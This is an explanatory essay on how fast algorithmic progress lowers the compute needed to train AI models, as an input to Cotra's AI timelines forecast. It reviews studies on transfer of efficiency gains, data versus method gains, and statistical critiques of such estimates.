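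Suppose that a transformative model has two components, each of which takes 10^30 FLOP to train in 2020. The compute for one halves every eight months, which is the central estimate for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (its 90 per cent confidence interval is about 2 to 22 months). The compute for the other halves every 36 months, the slow end of Christiano's range. After t months the total is

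R(t) = 10^30 × 2^(−t/8) + 10^30 × 2^(−t/36)

| Years after 2020 | Fast component (FLOP) | Slow component (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Fall in total | Slow component's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^30 | 1.0 × 10^30 | 2.0 × 10^30 | none | 50% |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 6.3 × 10^29 | 7.5 × 10^29 | 2.6-fold | 83% |
| 5 | 5.5 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^29 | 3.2 × 10^29 | 6.2-fold | 98% |
| 10 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 9.9 × 10^28 | 9.9 × 10^28 | 20-fold | 99.97% |

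After ten years, the fast component needs about 33,000 times less compute than at the start, but the total has fallen only 20-fold. The slow component accounts for nearly all the remaining compute, so the total would hardly change even if the fast component needed no compute.

A 20-fold fall in ten years averages one halving every 28 months, which is within the range Cotra chose. But the total halves about every 17 months over the first two years and only about every 36 months by the end of the decade. A forecaster who extrapolated from the early fall would greatly overestimate later progress.

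The starting amounts also matter. If the fast component needed 10^32 FLOP in 2020 and the slow one still needed 10^30, the total would fall about 990-fold in ten years, because the fast component would account for most of the initial compute. A forecaster using this argument would have to know which sub-problems take up most of the training and how fast each is improving.

All of this assumes that the components have nothing in common. Elsewhere in the report, Cotra gives an example in which they overlap. To automate customer-service calls, a developer might train a language model on text from the internet and then on transcripts of calls. She guessed that learning to write sensible English would be a significant fraction of the work. A similar process could produce a model that writes computer code. A developer who wanted both skills could do the general language training once and then add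 the specialised training for each.

If 90 per cent of each component's 10^30 FLOP is used to learn the same abilities, a single training run needs that 9 × 10^29 FLOP only once. Each of the two components needs another 10^29 FLOP for its own skills, so the total is 1.1 × 10^30 FLOP. The compute for these specialised skills still halves every eight months for one component and every 36 months for the other. The result now depends on how fast the compute for the shared abilities falls.

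| Relation between the components | Total in 2020 (FLOP) | Total in 2030 (FLOP) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 2.0 × 10^30 | 9.9 × 10^28 | 20-fold |
| 90% in common, halving every 8 months | 1.1 × 10^30 | 1.0 × 10^28 | 110-fold |
| 90% in common, halving every 36 months | 1.1 × 10^30 | 9.9 × 10^28 | 11-fold |

Shared abilities make the total compute requirement fall faster only if researchers are quickly getting better at teaching those abilities. If the fast component's rapid progress came from its specialised part, the total falls less than it would if the components shared no abilities, because most of the compute is now in the part that improves slowly.

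Researchers could test whether two skills draw on common abilities by training one network on both and comparing the compute used with the total for two separate networks that reach the same scores. Repeating the comparison with older and newer methods would show whether learning the common part now needs less compute. Cotra told Filan that models handling both text and images seemed to improve with scale in roughly the same way as text-only models, apart from a constant factor. This suggests that one training method can serve both, but it doesn't show that learning from text reduces the compute needed for images.

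### Incremental progress and breakthroughs

Cotra's halving times cover only what she called incremental progress, the steady improvement of network designs and learning procedures. She treated breakthroughs separately, defining them as advances that take the training of a transformative model from impossible, or astronomically difficult, to broadly feasible. A halving time can't describe a breakthrough because there is no earlier compute figure to halve. The same problem arises on a benchmark when an older method can't reach the performance threshold with any amount of compute.

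To allow for breakthroughs, Cotra put the probability that none of her anchors would be enough at 10 per cent in 2020. She lowered this gradually to 3 per cent by 2100 and distributed the difference among the anchors in proportion to their weights. She didn't model a breakthrough that would make one anchor much more likely than before. Her example of such a breakthrough was the chance that researchers know how to make the lifetime anchor work rising from 5 per cent in 2020 to 50 per cent by 2080. Moving from the medium-delay anchor to the lifetime anchor would cut the median requirement about three-million-fold, far more than any limit in her table allows. She told Filan that she didn't think changes of this kind were important.

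That judgement follows from an assumption behind the whole framework. Cotra supposed that some amount of compute within the biological range would let researchers train a transformative model within a few years without any new breakthrough, though breakthroughs could bring the date forward. She acknowledged that the framework isn't much use to people who reject this assumption. If someone gives the assumption a probability of 10 per cent, the framework can't produce more than a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI this century.

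During the interview Cotra changed these settings in her spreadsheet. Holding the probability that no anchor is enough at 10 per cent, instead of letting it fall, lowered the chance of an affordable transformative model by 2100 from about 80 to 70 per cent. Removing incremental progress lowered it to 60 per cent, and lowered the chance of one by 2036 from about 20 to 12 per cent. The halving times therefore matter more to the forecast than her allowance for breakthroughs, especially in the early years that most concerned Open Philanthropy.

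The two kinds of progress are hard to separate in practice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain and attributes most of it to the change from LSTMs to Transformers. That gain depends on scale, so a researcher with a small computer might have seen a modest improvement while one with a very large computer saw a near-breakthrough. Fitting a halving time to such a record spreads one large step over many years.

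### How much confidence Cotra had in the estimate

Cotra wrote that, of the forecast's four main inputs, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." She told Filan that people also knew less about algorithmic progress than about chip prices or willingness to spend, and that it varied the most between types of algorithm. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post releasing the draft, she warned that the estimates were still changing and that many of the inputs were not known precisely.

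Cotra used a probability distribution for the 2020 requirement but a single value for algorithmic progress for each anchor in each year, so the forecast doesn't reflect uncertainty about the halving time. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought that these fixed values made the forecast overconfident, according to Astral Codex Ten. If a forecaster thinks halving times of 12 and 48 months are equally likely, the requirement falls either about 1,000-fold or about 6-fold in ten years. The average halving time of 30 months gives a 16-fold fall, which is a poor estimate for either case.

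An exchange with Filan shows how loosely the evidence constrained the rate. He asked whether a version of the model made in 2050 would account for algorithmic progress up to then. Cotra replied that the basic argument from the brain hardly depends on when someone makes it. She said someone could have reached much the same estimate in 1960, and that she would then have assumed compute requirements would fall by one, two or even three orders of magnitude by the time of the conversation. Over 60 years, that is one halving every 6 to 18 years. A two-year halving time would give a billion-fold fall over the same period, unless progress had reached a limit. To guard against this problem, she made her distribution for the size of a transformative model wide enough that shifting it by ten years of algorithmic progress wouldn't change the overall picture much.

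Cotra also told readers that "there is massive room for judgment in whether and how much to shade upward", and that some would prefer to shade downward. She doesn't give their reasons in that passage, but Hernandez and Brown's paper supplies several: more tuning could only have raised the measured gain, the ImageNet series leaves out whatever AlexNet saved over earlier methods, and the other tasks showed faster progress. The choice of starting point matters as much as the adjustment. If Cotra had lengthened the six-month halving time for translation by the same proportions, she would have arrived at 9 to 16 months, which is still at least as fast as the unadjusted ImageNet rate. She had some reason to prefer the ImageNet series, though, because it is longer and the translation figure comes from a single pair of systems.

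## Do efficiency gains found on one task carry over to others?

Cotra's worry about proxies is partly testable, because researchers often try networks and training methods on tasks they weren't designed for. Most of these experiments compare accuracy, not compute, so they are only indirect evidence about her halving times. The answer also depends on what is supposed to carry over.

Both a network's learned abilities and the method used to train it can carry over to other tasks. A developer can reuse a network trained on dog breeds to recognise cats, because it can already pick out fur and ears. A network design that works well for dogs may also work well for satellite photographs when a developer trains it on those from scratch. Neither fact shows how much compute the method saves on the new task, which the forecast requires.

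Suppose a new design cuts the compute needed to reach a fixed score by ten times on the benchmark, photographs of dogs, and by three times on the target task, satellite photographs. The method carries over, but it halves the compute 3.3 times for dogs and only 1.6 times for satellite photographs. The ratio τ, which is the number of halvings on the target task for each halving on the benchmark, is then 0.48, and the halving time for satellite photographs is about twice as long as for dogs.

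### Better ImageNet classifiers on other images

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 image classifiers on 12 other image datasets, including pictures of food, birds, cars and textures. The classifiers' top-1 accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 71.6 to 80.8 per cent. The researchers used each classifier in three ways and checked how closely accuracy on the new datasets followed accuracy on ImageNet across the classifiers.

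| Use of the network | What carries over | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ImageNet network fixed and train a simple classifier on its output | Learned abilities | 0.99 |
| Continue training the whole network on the new pictures | Learned abilities and design | 0.96 |
| Train the same design on the new pictures from scratch | Design only | 0.55 |

The last row is the most relevant to a forecast of training compute, since it leaves out anything the network learned from ImageNet. Its correlation is modest overall but differs greatly between small and large collections. It was 0.29, which was not statistically significant, for the seven collections with fewer than 10,000 training pictures, and 0.86 for the larger ones. Better designs therefore seem to help on new pictures when there are enough to learn from.

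A correlation of 0.99 shows that the networks keep roughly the same order and spacing, but it doesn't give the size of an efficiency gain. Kornblith and colleagues did not count the compute each design needed to reach a fixed accuracy on birds or cars. They also found that networks with similar benchmark scores can differ in what they have learned. Some training settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point but, with the network kept fixed, changed accuracy on the other collections by about as much as swapping the worst of the 16 networks for the best. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* makes a similar claim about optimisers, the rules that adjust a network's numbers during training.

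All 12 datasets came from the web, as ImageNet did. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) instead chose six datasets that specialists had assembled for practical purposes. They trained 19 networks, from AlexNet to designs from 2022, on ImageNet and then on each new task. For the networks that scored above 70 per cent on ImageNet, they calculated how many points the score on each new task changed with each extra point on ImageNet.

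| Task | Points gained per extra ImageNet point |
|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 |
| Animals in automatic camera photographs | 0.11 |
| Melanoma in photographs of skin | 0.05 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| Diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs | 0.01 |
| Satellite images | 0.00 |

On four of the six tasks, better designs had brought little or no improvement since VGG, a network from 2014. For the retinal photographs, Fang and colleagues ruled out the explanation that older networks had already reached the best possible score. The winner of a public competition scored 0.936, where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors' grades. With larger images, extra data and more varied versions of each picture, the researchers' ResNet-50 reached 0.896. The deeper ResNet-152 did no better with the same treatment, reaching 0.890.

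This is a real problem for the expectation that benchmark accuracy will carry over, but a smaller one for the inference about compute. An efficiency gain would still lower the compute requirement without improving final accuracy. For example, one network could match another's accuracy on retinal photographs with a tenth of the compute. EfficientNet, the network behind the 44-fold gain on ImageNet, did slightly worse on the retinal and animal photographs, but the study didn't measure how much compute it needed to match an older network on them.

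### Changes to the Transformer

For language models, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented more than 40 small changes to the Transformer in one shared codebase. They kept the training settings fixed, along with either model size or FLOP. They tested each version on predicting missing text, on answering questions and summarising articles after further training, and on translating English into German.

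Most of the changes didn't meaningfully help, and many of those that did were minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used for the tests. So reported gains often disappeared when a change was tried in someone else's code. The changes that did help usually helped on all the language tasks, though a few versions did worse after further training but not on translation.

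The second finding matters more for halving times, because researchers calculate them from each year's most efficient systems, whose developers had already discarded most of the changes that don't work. Even if many proposed changes fail, the few that developers adopt could carry over well to other tasks.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the test with newer modifications. They compared 20 models, one standard and 19 modified, each with 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They trained all of them on the same 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with the same settings, then scored them on 12 sets of questions. Only two modifications beat the standard model under a strict statistical test, by 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points, and one of them failed to train at 3 billion parameters. Five were clearly worse.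 The researchers did not tune the settings for each modification, so some may have failed because they needed a different learning rate.

The size of a gain can depend on whether researchers measure text prediction or question answering. A modification called Sigmoid Attention was only 2.4 per cent worse than the standard model at predicting text, yet it scored 16 points lower on average on the questions. Another modification was 3 per cent worse at prediction and scored 6 points lower. The eight-month halving time in *Algorithmic progress in language models* is based on text prediction, so it may not describe the compute needed to answer questions correctly. Zhao and colleagues found this gap mainly for changes to the Transformer's attention mechanism, and they don't claim that prediction is unreliable in general.

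### Training speed-ups under fair comparison

Studies of faster training come closest to measuring the size of a gain, since they test how much time or data a method saves. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) tested six methods on two older language models, giving each method the same budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours on a reference machine. With 24 hours, none improved performance on later tasks.

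Several earlier studies compared a new method at the end of its training schedule with a standard method part-way through its own. The comparison was unfair because a network reaches its best score only towards the end of its schedule, when the adjustments are small. Kaddour and colleagues gave the standard method a schedule that ended at the point of comparison, and the new methods' advantage disappeared.

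*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of problem with newer optimisers, whose inventors typically claim to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Adjusting only AdamW's learning rate in a widely used training recipe made a small model train up to twice as fast, so a new optimiser compared with the unadjusted recipe could appear to double the speed without being any better. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, lists nine groups of settings that need attention before a comparison with AdamW is fair. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser carefully, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the best optimiser depended on the amount of training data relative to the model's size.

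These experiments mostly test whether a gain was real, which has to be settled before asking whether it carries over to other tasks. An exaggerated gain makes the benchmark's halving time too short, and no value of τ estimated from other tasks will fit it well. The ImageNet series is less likely to have this error because Hernandez and Brown gave the old network the favourable tuning.

An experiment on image generation gives more direct evidence about transfer between tasks. Researchers developed the optimiser Muon largely on language models, where Wen and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.3-fold for small models. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares it with AdamW on image generators of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. At every size, Muon gave a lower error after the same number of training steps, and it improved the best image-quality score by 12.9 to 19.1 per cent.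 But each step took longer, and over the main stretch of training AdamW reached the same error in less time. Part of Muon's extra time goes on communication between chips, which uses no FLOP, so Muon may compare better on compute than on time. Muon clearly works on images as well as text, but whether its efficiency gain carried over depends on whether one measures training steps, compute or time.

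### Why the source of a gain matters

An optimiser can help with both text and images because it adjusts the network's weights in the same way whatever the examples are about. The benefit of better training data depends more on the task. A developer who replaces forum posts with textbooks may need far less compute to reach a given score on science questions, but see no gain in programming. If most of a measured gain comes from data, its size on one benchmark may be a poor guide to its size on another.

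Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the gains due to better training recipes from those due to better text in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of these with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

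Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in scores. But the combined saving in compute was smaller than the product of the separate savings. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44-fold, while the measured gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Once a developer has the better text, the better recipe appears to save only a little more compute at this size.

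The combined figure corresponds to a halving time of about 18 months. If all of the recipe gain but none of the data gain carried over to another task, the saving there would be 3.7-fold and the halving time about 38 months. The implied τ is a little under 0.5, within the range that Cotra's adjustments imply. Real cases would fall somewhere between full transfer and none, but this example shows that a forecaster could defend a large adjustment on the evidence about data alone.

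In the same experiment, the Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than an older collection of ordinary web pages. Patel and Han think little of this specialised text helped with the test's multiple-choice questions, which were in everyday English. They expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would give very different numbers, and that different choices of data would do well on them.

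There are good reasons not to apply their ratio to the largest models. Small models can't store much information, so careful filtering helps them more. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality than with many passes over a small, excellent selection. Patel and Han also point out that many improvements to models were valuable because they made larger training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't appear as a saving at 10^19 FLOP. They did not test synthetic data, which AI models write, or material that companies pay experts to produce.

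Data gains can also carry over when developers reuse the method for selecting data rather than the data itself. The 2025 collection came from a program that learned to predict which web pages would improve a model's performance. That collection may be no use for recognising diseased leaves, but a developer could build a similar filter for pictures of leaves. The developer would have to repeat the work for the new task, and the size of the saving would depend on how many pictures there were to filter. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's related suggestion that automated researchers could find such improvements by trial and error.

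### How far the argument about data goes

Beren Millidge argued in *most algorithmic progress is data progress* that forecasters mislead themselves when they call all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic progress". Anson Ho of Epoch AI draws on this argument in a 2026 essay. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about ten-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2-fold to 50-fold. At ten-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. The two designs don't look different enough to Ho to explain a gain that large.

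Better data could explain part of it. Developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on data. They also use distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of a distilled version of the language model BERT that kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the original's training compute.

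That 3 per cent leaves out the compute for BERT itself. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce what an existing model can do, but Epoch AI notes that it doesn't let a developer reach new capabilities with the largest budget already in use. The first transformative model would have no equally capable model to copy, so a halving time that includes distillation gains would be too short for it.

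Ho isn't convinced that data explains all of the measured progress. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find extremely fast progress. Some new designs also save more compute in larger training runs, which would make measured progress look fast as runs grow. Ho thinks both explanations are probably important, though possibly neither accounts for the measured rate of progress.

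### The nanochat example

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) applies the distinction to a single case. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, using 32 Google chips for a week. Nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, using eight Nvidia chips for three hours. The cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests this drop might break down as follows.

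| Source | Factor | Lowers the FLOP needed? | Likely to help on other tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | No | Yes, where the work suits the chips |
| Better learning methods | 5 | Yes | Yes, for similar networks |
| Optimisation for the particular chips and model | 2.5 | No | In part, with new work for each set-up |
| Better data | 8 | Yes | Mainly on questions like those in the test |

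The factors come from Byrnes, and the last two columns follow from what each source does. Cheaper hardware is useful for almost any task, but Cotra's forecast already counts it in the price of computation, so including it in the halving time would count it twice. Optimisation here means keeping the chips busier or moving data less, which saves time and money without changing the number of operations.

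The remaining factors, methods and data, together reduce the FLOP needed 40-fold. If the methods carry over fully to another task, the size of the reduction on that task depends on the data.

| Share of the data gain that carries over, in halvings | Fall in compute over seven years | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40-fold | 16 months |
| Half | 14-fold | 22 months |
| None | 5-fold | 36 months |

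The 600-fold fall in cost amounts to a halving every nine months. A forecaster who applied that rate to the compute requirement of a very different task could get the halving time wrong by a factor of four, even if every number in the breakdown were right.

The numbers are rough. Byrnes says he wrote the post quickly, is far from an expert and didn't check the breakdown in detail. The four factors multiply to exactly 600, but he was looking for a plausible set that would explain that total, so the match isn't evidence for them. The hardware factor has the firmest basis, a trend of about 30 per cent more computation per dollar each year. Patel and Han used different recipes and a different test, and their results give some independent support for the view that data contributed more than methods.

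Commenters on the post also disagreed about which gains come from methods and which from data. One argued that synthetic data counts as algorithmic progress because better algorithms produce it. Another cited Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, as evidence of gains from something other than synthetic data or distillation. Gopher matched two families of 2023 models on a test of everyday reasoning with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher had learned from about 20 times as much text from books. Nobody in the exchange could determine whether the training method or the books explained the result. The difference matters for transfer because a better training method might help a model that writes programs, while more text from books might not.

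### When one model serves many tasks

General-purpose language models weaken Cotra's worry about proxies. Developers now train one model and use it for translation, programming, research and office work, so more efficient pretraining reduces the compute needed for all of these. Such a model also resembles the transformative model Cotra had in mind much more than an image classifier does.

There is some evidence that efficiency gains carry over to other tasks. The Transformer changes that worked for Narang and colleagues mostly worked on several language tasks, and scores on different benchmarks correlate closely enough for researchers to fit a single capability scale to them. Ho notes that Cotra lowered her estimate of progress partly because developers may tune models to benchmarks. He thinks this worry should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models do generalise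 "to some extent", though he wishes he could be more precise.

Scores on different tasks can rise together because one improvement helps everywhere or because developers collected data for each task separately. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes companies that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. If a model gets better at both because its developer trained it in environments for both, its progress is weak evidence of how well it would do a job for which nobody has built an environment.

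A general improvement also helps more when general training makes up more of the total. According to Wen and colleagues, pretraining accounted for over 95 per cent of the training cost of DeepSeek-V3. At that share, a method that only made pretraining ten times cheaper would reduce the total cost about 7-fold. If specialised training made up half of the total, the same method would reduce it only 1.8-fold. The reply to Cotra is therefore strongest for models whose abilities come mostly from pretraining. But Patel and Han attribute much of the progress of the last two years to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success.

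Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the strongest version of this concern, that AI would need millions of recorded attempts at every job and that collecting them would take years or decades. It argues that data shortages will probably slow AI progress but are unlikely to stop it from accelerating. On that view, if data gains transferred poorly, the compute requirement for transformative AI would still fall, but it would take longer to halve.

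## What do broader measures of capability show about falling compute requirements?

A measure that covers many skills reduces the problem of transfer, because a gain that helps with only one kind of task barely affects the overall result. Researchers have estimated the fall in compute requirements from how well language models predict text, how well they score across dozens of benchmarks combined, and how long a task they can complete. The central estimates range from about 3-fold to nearly 60-fold a year.

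Unlike Hernandez and Brown, none of these researchers retrained old networks. Most of them collected results for existing models, estimated how much of the improvement came from more training compute, and attributed the rest to better methods and data. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore also makes the estimate for methods and data wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this approach to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain.

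### Text prediction from 2012 to 2023

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text. Its loss is an average penalty for giving low probabilities to the tokens that came next, so a lower loss is better. For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and eight colleagues gathered the losses of more than 400 models on standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They took most of the results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. For 231 models, they also had the size, the amount of training text and the publication date.

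They started from a formula that relates loss to the scale of training:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants the researchers fitted to the data. To represent better methods, they multiplied N and D by factors that grow steadily with the publication date, so that a newer model performs like an older one with more parameters and more text. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so the gain in effective compute is the product of the two factors. For example, if better methods halve the parameters needed every 21 months and the text needed every 14 months, then over 42 months the parameters halve twice and the text halves three times. The compute needed therefore halves five times, or once every 8.4 months.

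They found the same halving time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. (The split between parameters and text in the example is invented.) They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which uses updated data, has a wider 95 per cent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, according to Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI. The central estimate is 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to three.

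Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold efficiency gain, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. The researchers caution that they did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. The largest single step they measured was the Transformer, with a compute-equivalent gain of about 7 (interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of ordinary progress. This means an older network would need about 7 times as much compute to match it.

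The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out everything developers do afterwards to make a model follow instructions or reason through a problem. It also can't show how much of the gain came from better text and how much from better use of the same text.

### Whitfill's criticism

The formula makes the quality of a model's methods depend only on its date, which ignores differences between laboratories in the same year. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this could seriously bias the result, because developers learn how good their methods are, for instance from small experiments, before deciding how much data and compute to use.

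Suppose a laboratory with excellent methods releases the leading model after training on a modest amount of text, while a competitor with worse methods uses a huge amount to keep up. In the records, extra text then seems to help very little, because the developers who used the most text had the worst methods. Fitting the formula will underestimate the effect of scale and attribute the rest of the improvement to the passage of time, so progress in methods looks faster than it was. If the best laboratories also use the most text, the error goes the other way. Whitfill gives arguments for both possibilities and doesn't choose between them.

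He roughly calculates how large the error could be. In the fitted formula, the yearly gain in data efficiency is β_year/β, where β measures how much the loss falls with more text and β_year measures how much it falls with a year of progress. The fitted β was about 0.04, but experiments that varied the amount of text and kept the methods fixed found a value of about 0.37. Using the larger value would make the estimated progress about nine times slower. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be about six years instead of 8.4 months. Ho described the criticism as potentially devastating for his own paper.

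The objection is sound, but the factor of nine is much less certain. The experiments used a formula with a term for irreducible loss, which the version preferred by Ho and his colleagues omits. If 85 per cent of a model's loss were irreducible, a β of 0.37 for the remainder would look like about 0.06 for the total, even if developers' choice of data introduced no bias. Omitting the term would also shrink β_year by about the same proportion, so the rate would hardly change. That fits the original paper's finding that including the term made little practical difference to the halving time. Whitfill calls the factor a first pass and says the two results could differ for many reasons.

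He also simulated the problem, using the real dates and amounts of text but an assumed true rate of 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 93 per cent when better methods went with less text (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5 per cent when they went with more (0.5). The size of these errors depends on how much he assumed laboratories differ. Experiments that assign compute or methods at random would avoid the bias. Records of cases where a laboratory's compute changed for reasons unrelated to its methods could also avoid it.

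### A single scale for 38 benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models answer nearly everything correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by combining 38 of them into one scale, with 1,324 scores from 179 models. Each model was tested on at least four benchmarks, and the overlap connects models that never took the same test. The formula is

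score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. As before, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of which word a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 per cent.

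A single number for each model predicts its benchmark scores quite well, accounting on average for 71 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. It predicts poorly where developers have specialised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A falling compute requirement on this scale is therefore an average over skills, some of which may be improving much more slowly.

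To separate methods from compute, the researchers used a second formula:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Capability is modeled as k ln(F) + b, where F is training FLOP, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models that one developer trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. Only three such families had enough data, all from Meta, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so doubling the training compute adds about 0.12 units of capability. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so the compute required for a fixed capability falls about 6-fold a year.

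The result depends heavily on which family supplies k.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Fall in compute requirement per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

When k is small, compute seems to explain little of the improvement, and the rest is attributed to better methods. The researchers were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, they got 9-fold a year, with estimates from 3 to 40. All these figures depend on the assumption that a year of progress saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs.

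### Catching up with earlier models

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a simpler method on recent models, with no k to estimate. He measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some earlier model already had. He took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and training compute from Epoch AI's database. For each score threshold, from 5 upwards in steps of five, he selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that had reached it. The slope of a line through those models gives the rate of progress.

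For models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall across the thresholds was 16-fold a year, or a halving about every three months. When Scher weighted the thresholds by how much he trusted each one, the average was 57-fold a year, or a halving about every two months. After also considering other estimates, he settled on 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and scored higher. That is an 11-fold fall in training compute, equivalent to about 47-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering and produced about seven times as many tokens on the same tests, so some of the computation had moved from training to use.

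Each line is fitted to only a few models, so an inefficient first model can make progress look implausibly fast. At a threshold of 45, the line starts with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, and the fitted rate is 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI gives a similar example, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. That would be an annual rate of 5^12, or 244 million-fold. The comparison between OpenAI Five and its rerun on Dota 2 had the same problem.

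Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had worked on the benchmark scale, challenged the estimate. He thought the result depended heavily on Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, because their developers had probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher repeated the analysis without these models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that he had been wrong on this point, though he thought the average had changed a lot given that only one or two models were removed.

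His criticism of the method's reliability is harder to answer. One version of the analysis used only the most trustworthy compute figures, and its rates still ranged from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, depending on the threshold. Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in a particular number from such data, but he still thought his earlier estimate of 3-fold should go up, since most of the rates were higher and that estimate covered only pretraining. Shah agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up progress.

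Even if the lines were reliable, Shah expected them to exaggerate the gains. Developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, and newer models are more likely to have seen the questions in training. More of them also reason at length, which raises scores but uses more computation per answer. Scher acknowledged the first two problems. He counted reasoning as progress, like any other improvement in methods, and thought running costs were usually too small to matter for the most dangerous uses. Shah replied that they do matter for economically useful work. Shah's view seems stronger for transformative AI, because Cotra's forecast depends on running many copies of the model throughout the economy.

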